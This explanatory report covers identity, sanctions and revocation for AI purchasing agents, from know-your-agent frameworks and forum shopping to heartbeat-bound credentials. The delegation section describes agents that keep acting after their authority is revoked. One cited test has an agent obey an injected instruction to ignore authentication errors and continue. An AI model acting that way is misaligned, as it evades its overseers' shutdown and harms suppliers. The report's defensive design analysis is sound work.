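Payment networks are already working on accepting one another's checks of AI agents. On 10 September 2026 Visa, Mastercard and Ant International, a digital payments company based in Singapore, announced that they had begun work on a shared "know-your-agent" framework. Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026), their joint press release, lists three parts:

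- Each agent has a link to a validated operator, cardholder or business, which makes its actions traceable across networks.
- Each agent undergoes an assessment against shared security and behaviour requirements.
- Each agent remains under continuous monitoring, based on its identity and its transactions.

The companies want to let an agent platform join several networks without repeating the same identity checks. This is a limited form of mutual recognition, in which one issuer accepts another's approval in place of some or all of its own checks. It is limited because each network would still do its own verification and make its own decisions.

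The plan is at an early stage. The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks* reports that each company already has its own protocol and that they will now "explore" ways to work towards common principles. The work covers payment systems in Singapore and runs through BuildFin.ai, a platform convened by the country's central bank. The parts supplier would gain nothing from the plan if its customers pay by bank transfer.

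The announcement does not cover what happens when one network suspends or revokes its approval, or whether the other networks would be told. The companies may be planning a rule for this, and each network's monitoring could catch some bad agents without one. But a network sees mainly its own transactions, so a thief who moves to a second network would start there with no suspicious history.

#### Sharing approvals without sharing withdrawals

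Mutual recognition makes each issuer's mistakes more harmful. Suppose ten networks each independently approve 5% of bad applicants, and a bad operator applies to all ten. If each network relies only on its own decision, the operator gets into an average of 0.5 networks. If approval by any network counts at all of them, the operator has a 40% chance of getting into all ten, which raises the average to four. Full recognition thus increases the operator's average reach eightfold, even though each network's error rate stays the same.

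The networks could make up for this by sharing withdrawals as quickly as approvals. Suppose the purchasing agent's operator first gained approval from network A, and network B accepted it on that basis. Then A withdraws its approval on Tuesday morning. The most that suppliers on network B could lose to this one agent depends on how B learns of the withdrawal:

| How network B learns of A's withdrawal | Largest possible loss |
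|---|---|
| A sends a notice, and B suspends within five minutes | About $400 |
| B checks A's records every hour | $4,000 |
| B checks A's records every day | $96,000 |
| B checks again only at a yearly renewal | $35 million |

The monitoring would almost certainly stop the agent long before the year was up. But the other networks should not have to rediscover a problem that the first could have reported to them.

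The three planned parts would provide some of what a system for sharing withdrawals needs. Traceability would let network B match a sanction from network A to one of B's own operators, provided both networks use the same identifier. Shared requirements would make B more likely to accept A's reasons. The networks would still have to agree on who sends a notice, how fast, and what the recipient must do with it.

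### Remedies and their costs

#### Shared sanction lists

The cheapest remedy for forum shopping is a shared list where every registry records its sanctions. Each entry would give the operator's company number, the sanction, its reason and date, and the registry's signature. The EU's Internal Market Information System (IMI) shows that a duty to report is not enough. Registries must also be required to check the list, and someone has to test whether they do both.

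The main drawback of applying each registry's suspensions everywhere is that errors spread. Suppose an honest operator is registered with ten registries, each of which wrongly suspends 1% of its honest operators a year. If the registries make these errors independently, the operator has nearly a 10% chance each year of losing all its approvals by mistake. Rivals would also have a reason to file false complaints with whichever registry investigates least carefully.

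Registries can limit this drawback by treating different sanctions differently. They can all reject a leaked key automatically, since there is nothing to disagree about. A registry that receives a misconduct notice from another registry should place a short hold on the agent, review the case, and make its own decision. If it keeps its approval, it should publicly state that it reviewed the other registry's sanction and give its reasons.

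This would allow honest disagreement and make it visible. West Virginia's board could still license the doctor from Saskatchewan, but patients would see both decisions. Some suppliers' software might treat the mark on an operator's record as a ban, which is unfair if the first registry was wrong, so the operator would still need a way to appeal to that registry.

#### A duty to ask every earlier issuer

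An agent registry could ask operators for an attestation of good standing from every earlier registry, as the General Medical Council (GMC) does with doctors from abroad. But this relies on operators to name all their earlier registries, and a dishonest operator will leave out the one that suspended it.

With software, the new registry can query every known registry, not just those the applicant lists. It can also repeat the queries later to catch operators that already held credentials from several registries when one suspended them. If ten registries each have 10,000 operators, and each queries the other nine about all of its operators once an hour, the total is 250 queries a second, which a single server could probably handle.

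The larger problem is delay when a registry does not answer. If an application cannot proceed without an answer, a registry can obstruct operators that want to leave for a competitor. But a lax registry can protect its former customers by ignoring the question if silence counts as approval. A reasonable compromise is to grant a provisional credential after a day or two, with a low spending limit until the answer arrives.

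#### Recognition that lapses

Registries could agree to recognise one another's approvals on the condition that each keeps reporting its sanctions. Every registry would publish a signed report each day, even if it had suspended nobody. If a registry's reports stopped for two days, the others would stop accepting its new credentials. A missing daily report would be obvious, unlike Slovakia's missing alerts, which looked like a lack of misconduct.

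This remedy penalises honest operators for their registry's failure. Recognising existing credentials until they expire, as Google did with Entrust's, would be fairer because it would give operators time to move to another registry. Suppliers would still face some risk from suspended operators whose sanctions the registry had not reported.

A lax registry can report no suspensions every day. Comparing its figures with those of other registries will expose this only if it is large. If registries usually suspend 1% of operators a year, one with 10,000 operators should report about 100 suspensions a year and would almost never report none by chance. One with 100 operators should report about one, and would report none in 37% of years even if it enforced its rules. Small registries therefore need audits of individual files, which cost more than comparing figures.

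#### A gatekeeper

A marketplace or payment network could decide which registries' credentials count and remove lax registries, as browser makers do with certificate authorities. How much this helps depends on where the errors come from. If 19 registries are strict and one accepts everybody, removing that one solves the problem. But if 50 registries each independently accept a bad applicant 5% of the time, removing one lowers the chance that an applicant who tries them all will succeed only from 92.3% to 91.9%. In that case, the marketplace or network would do better to accept fewer registries or demand more careful checks from all of them.

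A gatekeeper also has its own interests. A payment network that runs an agent registry could declare its competitors lax and gain their customers. It should therefore publish its criteria and evidence before it removes anyone, although the delay gives bad operators more time to use the registry.

A supplier can limit forum shopping on a small scale by restricting which registries it accepts. If it accepts credentials from three registries instead of ten, a bad operator's chance of holding an accepted credential falls from 40% to 14%. The supplier also loses any honest customers who have credentials only from the other seven, so it would have to weigh the fraud it avoids against those lost sales.

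#### A single registry

With one registry for all agents, operators could not shop around. But having several registries gives more chances to honest operators rejected by mistake, as well as to bad ones. Suppose 990 honest and 10 bad operators apply, and a registry rejects 95% of the bad ones and, by mistake, 5% of the honest ones. A single registry would reject about 50 honest operators and have a 40% chance of accepting at least one bad one. With ten independent registries, almost every honest operator would eventually find one that accepted it, but so would about four of the bad ones.

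A good appeals process could readmit most of the 50, but the other problems with a single registry are harder to fix. The registry could raise its fees without losing customers, an outage would affect every supplier, and a government that controlled it could exclude foreign companies. Countries that would not share a single recognition for nurses are also unlikely to let one body make their decisions about AI agents.

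A single database of sanctions is more realistic, since many registries could use it and still decide for themselves. Norway's minister suggested something similar for doctors. Combined with hourly checks and published reasons for disagreement, the database would let suppliers see most forum shopping without giving one organisation control over who may trade.

The database would work only if registries could recognise the same operator in one another's records. OCCRP's reporters had to check thousands of possible matches because many of their records identified doctors only by name. One doctor they found in Poland had changed names since the ban. Registries can avoid most false matches by recording the company number, but an operator with a reason to hide can register a new company and get a new number.

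## Returning under a new identity after revocation

An operator that has lost its approval can return to the same registry under a new identity instead of looking for a laxer one. Its owner registers a new company, copies the purchasing agent to a new account, generates new keys and applies again. Even if every registry is strict and shares all its sanctions, none has a record of the new company. The revocation applies only to the old company, and the people behind it still have their software, their skills and whatever they stole.

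Researchers use the term "whitewashing" for discarding an old identity and returning under a new one to escape the consequences of bad behaviour. *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms* (Feldman and Chuang, 2005) finds that repeated whitewashing weakens systems of reward and punishment that would otherwise be stable.

### Why honest newcomers pay for free restarts

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models an online community as a repeated game. Each round pairs players at random, and each player either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If one cheats a cooperator, the cheat gets 2 points and the victim loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Everyone can see what each name has done before. After each round, a fixed share of the players, α, leaves for good, and the same number of newcomers arrives.

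Everyone can cooperate when names are permanent, because a cheat gains 1 point but loses 2 in the next round, when the next partner retaliates. If new names are free, the cheat can return as a newcomer and escape retaliation. As long as the others treat newcomers well, the cheat gains from cheating every time.

The players could agree that everyone will cheat as soon as anyone does. That would deter deliberate cheating, but a single malicious player or mistyped key would end cooperation for the whole community. Friedman and Resnick's more robust solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating even though established players sometimes cheat them. Starting again under a new name then puts a player at a disadvantage, because they are treated as a newcomer.

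The dues must cancel out the 1 point that a cheat gains. A cheat stays for another round with probability 1 − α. Returning as a newcomer then costs 2 points if the next partner is an established player who collects dues, and 1 point if the partner is another newcomer, from whom the cheat could otherwise have collected. If established players collect dues in a share *q* of rounds, and mistakes are rare in a large community, deterrence requires:

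*(1 − α) × q × [2(1 − α) + α] ≥ 1*

The smallest sufficient *q* is therefore 1/[(1 − α)(2 − α)]. If 10% of players leave each round, established players must cheat newcomers about 58% of the time. An honest newcomer who meets an established player in the first round then loses 0.17 points on average, instead of gaining 1.

Across all players, the average score per round falls only from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95, because each honest player is new only once. But a player who wants to play only one round never recovers the dues. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does significantly better in a large community where players occasionally make mistakes. Suspicion of newcomers therefore results from free names, and urging players to be more welcoming would not remove it.

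In trade, dues take the form of worse terms for newcomers. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping. If the parts supplier gives established operators 30 days to pay but requires cash in advance from new ones, a new operator forgoes up to $2.88 million of credit, and some honest firms could not afford to start without it.

### When cheating and restarting pays

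An operator gains by cheating and coming back if:

*gain > price of a new identity + value of the standing lost + bond forfeited*

A bond is money that the operator deposits with the registry and loses if the registry finds serious misconduct. Suppose the purchasing agent's operator diverts the parts it orders on credit and resells them at half price, making $2,000 an hour. A new company and a new application cost $2,000. Good standing is worth $500 a month more than a newcomer's terms and takes a year to rebuild, so losing it costs another $6,000. Without a bond, revocation costs the operator $8,000 in total, so it profits if it can steal for more than four hours.

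| Time until suppliers stop accepting orders | Gain from theft | Bond needed to remove the profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $2,000 | None |
| 4 hours | $8,000 | None |
| 1 day | $48,000 | $40,000 |
| 30 days | $1,440,000 | $1,432,000 |

A registry can therefore ask for a smaller bond if it detects theft and revokes credentials faster. Suppliers can also reduce the bond needed by limiting how much an agent may owe, but the limit has to apply to its total debt across all suppliers. Otherwise an operator could owe $10,000 to each of 50 suppliers and disappear with parts worth $500,000.

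The table assumes that the registry always proves the theft. If it proves only four thefts in five, the one-day bond must rise to $52,000, because the thief keeps the gain either way. The bond must also grow with the operator's business. An operator that runs 100 such agents could steal $4.8 million in a day, so a flat $40,000 bond would hardly deter it.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) analyses bonds proportional to the business an agent handles. In its model, a good reputation attracts more business, which gives the agent more future income to protect but also more money to steal, so a long, clean record is not always reassuring. In the baseline example, the agent earns a 6% fee on the money it handles and could steal 70% of it. The bond would have to be roughly 60% of the money entrusted to the agent if it ignored its future income, but an agent that cares about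 future business needs a smaller bond.

Gatta and colleagues also find that larger bonds make honest agents put less effort into quality, because tying up money makes extra business less profitable. They recommend the smallest bond that prevents cheating. Their model also suggests that restarting with no record deters an agent with a well-established record more than keeping the same identity with a lower score. Losing the old record is a penalty if a new one takes time to build.

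### One operator passing for many

An operator can also prepare replacement identities before it is barred. This is a form of Sybil attack, in which one party poses as several. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions.

Two strangers can prove that they are different parties only by doing something that one party could not do alone. For example, a supplier could ask each new agent to solve a puzzle that takes an ordinary computer a minute. An operator with 1,000 computers could pose as 1,000 agents. If the supplier tests agents one after another, a single computer can solve the puzzle for any number of them.

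References from other agents don't solve the problem. If a newcomer needs references from three accepted agents, an operator that already controls three can admit as many more as it likes. Even an operator with one computer can get references for several identities by presenting each to a different group of suppliers at a different time. Douceur concludes that preventing this would require everyone to have nearly equal resources and tests to run simultaneously across the whole system.

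A central registry makes it possible to stop revoked agents from returning under new identities, but does not guarantee it. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method to ensure that each party gets only one identity. In practice, someone has to check by hand or in person, which is expensive, and the authority must also find and revoke stolen identities.

ERC-8004, a standard for open registries of AI agents on public blockchains, lacks such checks. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied all 173,473 registrations on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. An agent's owner and operator can't rate it, but anyone else can, without proving they have dealt with it. An owner can evade this rule by opening another account. Among agents rated on a scale of 0 to 100, one more top rating was enough to raise the median agent's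 average to 90. Submitting that rating cost about a quarter of a cent on Base, the cheapest of the three blockchains.

Xiong and colleagues looked for fake reviewers by tracing who first funded each reviewer's account. On Base, they flagged 90.6% of reviewers as part of a group with a common funder. Without those reviewers' ratings, 86.8% of the rated agents would have none left. A common funder suggests that reviewers are fake but does not prove it, because unrelated customers of one currency exchange could also share a funder. The standard warns against averaging ratings from all reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues find that the better filters it relies on do not yet exist.

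### Matching a new name to an old record

Matching a new identity to a revoked one can be hard even with people, who can't be copied as AI agents can. Fülöp and colleagues found a gynaecologist who is banned from working in the UK and practises under a changed name in Kalisz, Poland. Poland requires doctors from other EU countries to document that no authority has suspended them or withdrawn their right to practise over serious misconduct. An official who relied only on a search for the new name would probably have missed the British ban.

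Fülöp and colleagues think the Polish medical chamber may have decided that the offence was not serious enough to stop the doctor from working, so the name change may not explain why the doctor could still practise. But the case shows that a register needs to record something more durable than a name. A doctor's date of birth and medical degree stay the same after a name change, while a new company can have a new name, number, address and bank account.

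A registry could search for less obvious links, such as shared directors, phone numbers or payment accounts, but it would then also match some honest applicants to somebody else's record. Suppose 10,000 operators apply, of which 20 are barred ones returning. Two possible matching rules would give these results:

| | Loose rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of returning operators it flags | 90% | 50% |
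| Share of honest applicants it flags | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Returning operators flagged | 18 | 10 |
| Honest applicants flagged | 50 | 5 |
| Returning operators missed | 2 | 10 |

Under the loose rule, almost three quarters of the flagged applicants are honest, because honest applicants are far more common. The registry should therefore use the rule only to decide whom to question. It should show flagged applicants the record they may match and let them explain, for example, that hundreds of companies use the same accountant's address. Automatic refusal would be reasonable only for a match that is very unlikely to occur by accident, such as reuse of a key that the registry revoked for fraud.

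### Why agents make restarting easier

An operator can copy an agent, with its instructions, tools and memory, in minutes, and the copy works as well as the original from its first task. A dismissed employee who takes a false name, by contrast, has to find new work and can hold only so many jobs.

Some services check that each account belongs to a unique human by scanning a body part or examining the person's social connections. These checks don't carry over to AI agents. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that an agent has no body to examine and that duplicating its abilities costs almost nothing.

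Registration is also easy to automate. Xiong and colleagues found that 446 bulk transactions on the Ethereum blockchain had created 15,607 agent identities, nearly half the total there. One transaction created 182. Some platforms register identities in bulk to distribute them to users. An account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, transferred 6,909 of its 6,975 identities to separate addresses. A registry therefore can't treat every large batch as an attack, but a barred operator could hide spare identities in one.

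Requiring newcomers to build a track record is a weaker test for agents because they can build one quickly. If a supplier trusts a buyer after 1,000 paid orders, a person who places one a day needs almost three years, while a purchasing agent that places 20 an hour needs 50 hours. Probation for agents should therefore require a minimum number of weeks as well as a minimum number of orders.

### What could anchor an agent's identity

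*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats tying each agent to a verified principal as a foundational control, because it lets others see when several agents belong to the same party. The anchors proposed for this link differ in how hard they are to replace.

#### A registered legal entity

GLEIF proposes tying each agent to a registered organisation. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) reports GLEIF's argument that agentic payments need such a link.

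A barred operator can cheaply form another shell company and return under its name. A registry can make this harder by recording the people who own and run each company and by naming those responsible in any sanction. Some owners will still hide behind companies in jurisdictions that keep ownership secret. If the registry can't find out who controls an applicant, it should refuse the applicant or keep its credit limit very low.

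#### A verified human owner

People can't create new selves as easily as new companies, but many have good reasons not to reveal their names to everyone they deal with. Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, which protect privacy through a technique called a blind signature:

1. A person creates a new key for use in one marketplace and disguises it mathematically.
2. The person sends the disguised key to an intermediary and proves their real identity.
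3. The intermediary checks that it has never certified a key for this person in this marketplace, and signs the disguised key without learning what it is.
4. The person removes the disguise. The intermediary's signature remains valid on the real key.

Friedman and Resnick compare an intermediary's blind signature on a trader's key to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. Other traders can see that the key's owner has only one, but neither they nor the intermediary can see who the owner is. If the marketplace bars the key, its owner can't get another.

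A barred operator could pay someone else to apply. Friedman and Resnick expect most people to be very reluctant to lend their real identity, but that is less convincing for someone who never plans to run an agent and so has little to lose. Still, if that person charges $5,000, restarting costs the operator $5,000 more. The scheme also has a drawback for business purchasing, because a supplier with an unpaid invoice can't sue an anonymous key.

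#### A bond or insurance

A bond works even if the registry never learns who the operator is, but the same sum matters much more to some operators than to others. Friedman and Resnick imagine rich players who value money at a hundredth of what poor players do. If 10% of players leave each round, an entry fee that deters the rich would cost a poor player the equivalent of about 111 points, but a poor player would earn only 10 points over an average stay of ten honest rounds.

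A bond burdens honest operators less than a fee because they get it back, but they still have to raise the money. At 10% interest, a $40,000 bond costs $4,000 a year, which would drive out an operator that makes $3,000 a year from its agent. An insurer could guarantee the bond for a smaller annual premium, and with its own money at risk, it would have good reason to investigate who the applicant really is. But it might refuse small or new operators because it knows least about them.

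#### A hash of the code or model

A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes completely if even one character of the file changes. If the hash served as an agent's identity, an honest operator would lose that identity with every update, and a barred operator could get a new one by adding a space. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) makes the related criticism that existing identity and reputation methods assume stable identities and don't directly address code replacement or evolving agents.

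A hash of the model would also give honest and barred operators the same identity whenever they ran identical copies.

#### Earned history

An agent's record of past dealings is direct evidence of how its operator behaves. But honest newcomers have no record, and dishonest ones can manufacture a record by trading with themselves. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), Cheng and Friedman proved that no reputation system that treats all participants alike can resist Sybil attacks. Some systems that treat participants differently can resist them, for example by starting from parties the observer already trusts.

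*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng et al., 2026) takes this approach. It rates a seller by following chains of past payments outwards from a buyer's own trusted network. Fake accounts that pay only each other are not connected to that network, so their payments don't affect the rating. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than manipulating a standard method based on similarities between buyers. A parts supplier would instead need to rate buyers, which would probably require other suppliers to share their payment records.

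*AgentValve* (2026) limits the money at risk without trying to detect fake identities. If three honest firms each extend $500 of credit to an operator's group of agents, the group can take at most $1,500 from them, whether it contains one identity or 1,000.

Operators can also sell a good record. Each ERC-8004 identity is a transferable token, so a barred operator could buy one along with years of favourable ratings. But a ban on sales would also remove a reason to behave well. In a model by the economist Steven Tadelis, which Friedman and Resnick cite, owners protect a good name until the end because they can sell it. A registry could allow sales but publish every change of control and return the buyer to a newcomer's credit limit.

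For the purchasing agent, the registry should tie the credential mainly to the company and the people who control it. It can also require a bond that rises with the operator's credit limit, while offering a low limit without a bond so that small firms can start. The limit should then rise gradually as the operator builds a good record. A revoked operator could still return by hiring someone to register in their own name, but it could steal little at first.

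### Who inherits a sanction

#### A barred operator sells its agents

Suppose the barred operator tries to sell its purchasing agents to another firm for $50,000. If the sanction stays with the software, an honest buyer will pay much less, which may leave less money to repay cheated suppliers. But if any sale removes the sanction, the owner can sell the agents to a cousin's company for $1 and keep running them.

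The registry should ask the buyer to show who paid, who now controls the agents, and whether the seller will receive any of their future income. A genuine buyer can easily provide the contract and bank records. The agents should then take on the buyer's standing and receive new keys. The registry should revoke the old keys, because the seller may have kept copies of them and the software.

#### A new firm hires the barred firm's staff

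Suppose a new firm hires 20 of the barred firm's 25 employees. If two directors organised the theft and the others knew nothing about it, a sanction on every former employee would punish at least 18 innocent people. It would also discourage reporting, because an engineer who exposed a theft would lose their own career.

When a registry revokes an operator's credential, it should name the operator's directors in the sanction, after giving them a hearing. If one of them later owns a new firm, or works there as a "consultant" who holds its signing key, the registry should treat the firm as the old operator under a new name. If the new firm only shares many staff, an office and customers with the old one, the registry would have reason to ask questions, but not to refuse it automatically.

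#### An honest firm runs the same model

An honest firm should not be sanctioned just because it uses the same model as a barred firm. But if the model itself caused the harm, for example by ordering ten times the quantity requested, the registry should suspend its use for purchasing until somebody fixes it. The registry should also warn every operator that uses the model, without marking any of them as dishonest.

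A version that the barred firm trained or modified needs more care, because it may contain behaviour hidden from the new user. Before letting that version place orders, the registry could require an independent test and a separate program that limits the agent's spending.

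## When a revocation has taken effect among delegated agents

Even if a registry bars the right operator and recognises it when it returns, the operator's agents can keep buying. A revocation starts when the issuer announces it and is complete only when nobody can still act on the withdrawn authority. Delegation lengthens the time between the two.

Suppose the purchasing agent has two sub-agents. An ordering agent sends orders to the parts supplier, and a freight agent, which belongs to a haulage broker, books lorries to collect the parts. The freight agent also works for the manufacturer's sales agent. Each grant of authority is a link in a delegation chain that begins with the manufacturer. At nine on Tuesday the manufacturer withdraws the purchasing agent's mandate and shuts the agent down. By then the ordering agent holds its own permission, the supplier has stored a "good" status, three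 orders are waiting in a queue, and a lorry is on its way.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines the usual signs that an agent has stopped. An acknowledged cancellation proves only that somebody received the request. The end of a process proves only that one program stopped, and a revoked token proves only that its issuer no longer accepts it. None of these signs shows whether a message is still waiting in another company's queue, or whether a sub-agent can still use a credential it received earlier.

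### Which sub-agents should stop

The ordering agent should stop, because all its authority came through the purchasing agent. The freight agent should drop the purchasing agent's jobs and keep its sales work. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give the general rule: a sub-agent loses its authority if every chain from a principal to it used the withdrawn link. If *G* is the network of grants and *e* is the withdrawn link, the agents to revoke are:

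*reach(G) − reach(G without e)*

Here *reach* means all the agents that at least one unbroken chain connects to a principal.

Simpler rules can revoke too many agents or too few. Revoking everything below the purchasing agent also ends the freight agent's sales work, while revoking only agents in the operator's own system misses sub-agents at other companies. Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each on LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents. In 13 of the 25, some sub-agent had more than one parent, and in eight, companies shared a sub-agent. Revoking everything below the withdrawn link would have wrongly cut off a shared agent in 320 cases. The results show that ordinary agent software produces this kind of sharing, though a sample of 25 can't show how common it is in business.

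Software also has to process simultaneous withdrawals together. If the manufacturer withdraws both the purchasing grant and the sales grant, the freight agent should stop. A program that checks each withdrawal separately will treat the other grant as still in place both times, and let the freight agent continue.

The rule applies only when any one grant is enough. If the broker required approval from both purchasing and sales, losing either approval should stop the freight agent.

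A surviving sub-agent could also use its other grant to finish the revoked agent's jobs. Zhu and Wang allow this only if that grant independently covers the job, and only after a new authorisation decision that leaves a signed record. The freight agent therefore could not use a sales mandate for outgoing deliveries to collect the purchasing agent's valves.

Singla's draft protocol limits how far delegation can go. A chain may have at most ten delegations below the principal's first agent, with a default of three, and no agent may grant more than it holds. When a revocation request asks for it, the registry must revoke all the agent's descendants within 15 seconds, and every copy of the registry must have the change within 60. But the default is not to write these revocations for descendants, so an operator in a hurry could forget them. (If the principal withdraws its own approval, everything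 below becomes invalid either way.)

The protocol has another weak point for shared sub-agents. A parent generates its sub-agent's key and must then delete its own copy, but Singla acknowledges that nobody outside can check the deletion. If a hijacked purchasing agent had created the freight agent and kept a copy of that agent's key, it could go on booking lorries in the freight agent's name. The freight agent should get a new key before it continues.

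AEGIS's *Revocation and Kill-Switch Semantics* (2026), a draft standard for governing agents, has similar rules. It requires revocation to reach the full depth of the delegation chain but leave grants from other sources in place, and it requires an emergency stop to take effect everywhere within 60 seconds. The draft leaves revocation across organisations to a later version, so it does not yet specify how the haulage broker would learn of the withdrawal.

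### Requests that have already passed the check

Even after a system has registered a revocation, it can carry out a request that it approved earlier. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested this on Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines. The test paused a request just after Kubernetes had approved it, deleted the permission, and confirmed that Kubernetes refused a new request. In all 30 trials, the paused request still took effect once released.

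Kafka, a system that passes messages between programs, had the same gap. After every server in a Kafka cluster had applied a revocation, a request that one server had approved earlier still went through. In a third system, NATS, the counters showed no messages stored or pending, but a program that had already received a message still acted on it in all 30 trials.

Santos-Grueiro uses the term "effect frontier" for the last moment at which anyone can prevent an effect, and argues that authority ends only when nothing can still cross that frontier improperly. For a parts order, that moment is probably when the parcel leaves the warehouse. A supplier that accepts an order at 08:50 and ships it at 15:00 has about six hours to check the status again. If the status has changed, the supplier can ask the manufacturer whether it still wants the parts.

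Systems that act immediately need a fence, which blocks new use of the withdrawn authority and reports success only when earlier requests have finished. Santos-Grueiro built one for Kafka. It stopped the forbidden writes in all ten trials and let the permitted ones finish. It also reduced Kafka's message throughput by 15% to 19% in a small test cluster, which would matter more to a busy exchange than to a supplier handling one order every three minutes.

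Tests by Zhu and Wang support blocking a revoked action at the system that receives it. Zhu and Wang scheduled an action, withdrew its authority in different ways, and let the action arrive. The receiving system accepted it both times when the worker had only acknowledged a cancellation, and again when the issuer had withdrawn the authority but the receiving system had no fence. With a fence, it rejected the action both times. The tests used dummy actions on one machine, so they check the logic but don't measure how often real agents act late.

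Zhu and Wang propose judging a shutdown complete, incomplete, or, if evidence is missing, indeterminate. A timeout never counts as success. If the haulage broker doesn't reply, the manufacturer should record that it doesn't know whether the freight agent has stopped.

### Six stages from announcement to effect

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a revocation into six stages. Their systems use gateways, programs that check an agent's permission before passing on its request. Gateways often store permissions to save time, so a revocation has to reach each one.

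| Stage | What has happened | At the parts supplier |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | The registry has suspended the operator |
| C1 | The sender has queued a signed notice | The notice is waiting to go out |
| C2 | The recipient has acknowledged it | The supplier's server has replied "received" |
| C3 | The recipient has verified and stored it | The notice is in the supplier's database |
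| C4 | Every gateway has applied it | All the supplier's order systems refuse the agent |
| C5 | No forbidden effect has occurred during a set period | No new order from the agent has led to a shipment |

Evidence that ends at C3 can't establish completion without a further guarantee, for example that a gateway refuses every request when it loses contact. Without one, two runs can have identical records up to C3 and then differ. In the first, every gateway applies the notice and refuses the agent. In the second, one gateway never receives the notice from the database and lets a request through. Anyone who sees only the records up to C3 must give the same verdict on both runs, and either "complete" or "incomplete" would be wrong for one of them.

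#### The 16-machine experiment

Liu and colleagues tested this gap on 16 rented cloud machines. An identity server sent each revocation to two receivers, A and B, and each receiver passed it on to four gateways. Every test block had three phases, with 225 requests in each:

1. In normal operation, all eight gateways received the revocation and refused all 225 requests.
2. The researchers then blocked only the path from receiver B to its gateways. B still acknowledged and stored the notice, but its four gateways let through 112 of the 225 requests. All 112 took effect, creating 56 files and 56 database entries.
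3. After they removed the block, all the gateways refused all 225 requests.

All 30 blocks gave exactly these numbers, and so did a repeat of the whole experiment on a second set of machines. The share of requests that got through was 49.78% because the researchers had assigned 112 of the 225 requests to B's gateways beforehand. If B had served one gateway in eight, the share would have been about an eighth. The experiment shows that forbidden effects can occur even when a notice has been delivered and stored, but not how often this happens in deployed systems.

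#### The repeat with a working agent

Those requests came from a fixed list. Liu and colleagues also used an existing test agent that chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. They gave it ten tasks involving files and databases, revoked its authority after its first tool call, and let it continue.

| | Normal delivery | One stage of delivery blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
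| Runs in which the agent made later calls | 17 | 18 |
| Later calls | 31, all denied | 344, all allowed |
| Effects | 0 | 145 |

The agent made far fewer calls under normal delivery, probably because it gave up after a refusal or two, so comparing 344 with 31 does not measure how much harm the fault did. In four of the 20 faulty runs it changed nothing. The agent completed the task in only four of 60 runs, 20 of which had no revocation. A more capable agent might have done more or less damage.

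Liu and colleagues also hoped, based on an earlier simulation, that giving riskier agents priority would reduce harm by at least 30%. In 204 runs of outside tasks, the method did no better than treating all agents alike, and its estimated results were slightly worse. These results give suppliers no evidence for checking some agents less often than others.

### Heartbeat-bound credentials

The methods so far depend on news of the revocation reaching the supplier. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes that sub-agents lose their authority when they stop receiving news. Their parent keeps signing short proofs that it is still running, called heartbeats, and a sub-agent's credential works only with a recent one:

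1. The parent derives the sub-agent's key from its own and issues a credential that is tied to the parent's heartbeat key.
2. Every ten seconds, the parent signs the number of the current ten-second interval and sends it to its sub-agents.
3. When a sub-agent wants to act, the supplier sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs this together with the latest heartbeat.
4. The supplier compares the heartbeat's interval with its own clock and rejects it if it is more than 30 seconds old. It then checks the parent's signature with a stored public key, the tie between the credential and the parent, and the sub-agent's signature.
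5. When the parent stops, its last heartbeat soon becomes too old, and every sub-agent fails the check.

The supplier doesn't need to contact anyone at step 4. If heartbeats come every *h* seconds, the supplier accepts them up to age *W*, and clocks differ by at most *ε*, a sub-agent can outlast its parent by at most:

*W + h + ε*

With the suggested settings, this is 40 seconds (30 + 10) plus the clock error. At its usual pace, the ordering agent places about $44 of orders in 40 seconds.

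#### What the tests found

The longest delay that Deochake measured with these settings was 39.2 seconds. In a test with 49 AI agents on four levels and a 20-second limit, stopping the top agent cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds. In one stress test, a sub-agent two levels down lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the 8-second limit. The checks made agents' tasks take 0.71% longer.

In another test, an agent received a malicious instruction to ignore authentication errors and continue. It obeyed, but all ten of its further calls failed. With only instructions and filters to restrain it, the agent had made 20 successful calls.

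Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement, comparing a 40-second delay with an access token that lasts an hour. Compared with a five-minute certificate, the improvement is 7.5-fold. A 40-second token would limit the delay equally well, but every agent would have to keep fetching new ones from the issuer, whereas one heartbeat serves all of a parent's sub-agents.

A short expiry time also doesn't limit how much agents can spend before their credentials expire. After their parent was shut down, five agents made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds, or about four a second. At that rate, a supplier that accepted every order could take $32,000 of orders in 40 seconds. The supplier should therefore also limit how fast an agent can order.

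#### What heartbeats assume

This method works only if the parent's heartbeats actually stop. A thief who has copied the parent's heartbeat key can keep signing them, and the supplier then has to learn of the theft some other way. Deochake proposes keeping the key in secure hardware. Heartbeats would not have helped with Tuesday's original problem, in which a thief had stolen the operator's signing key, unless the operator kept its heartbeat key separately.

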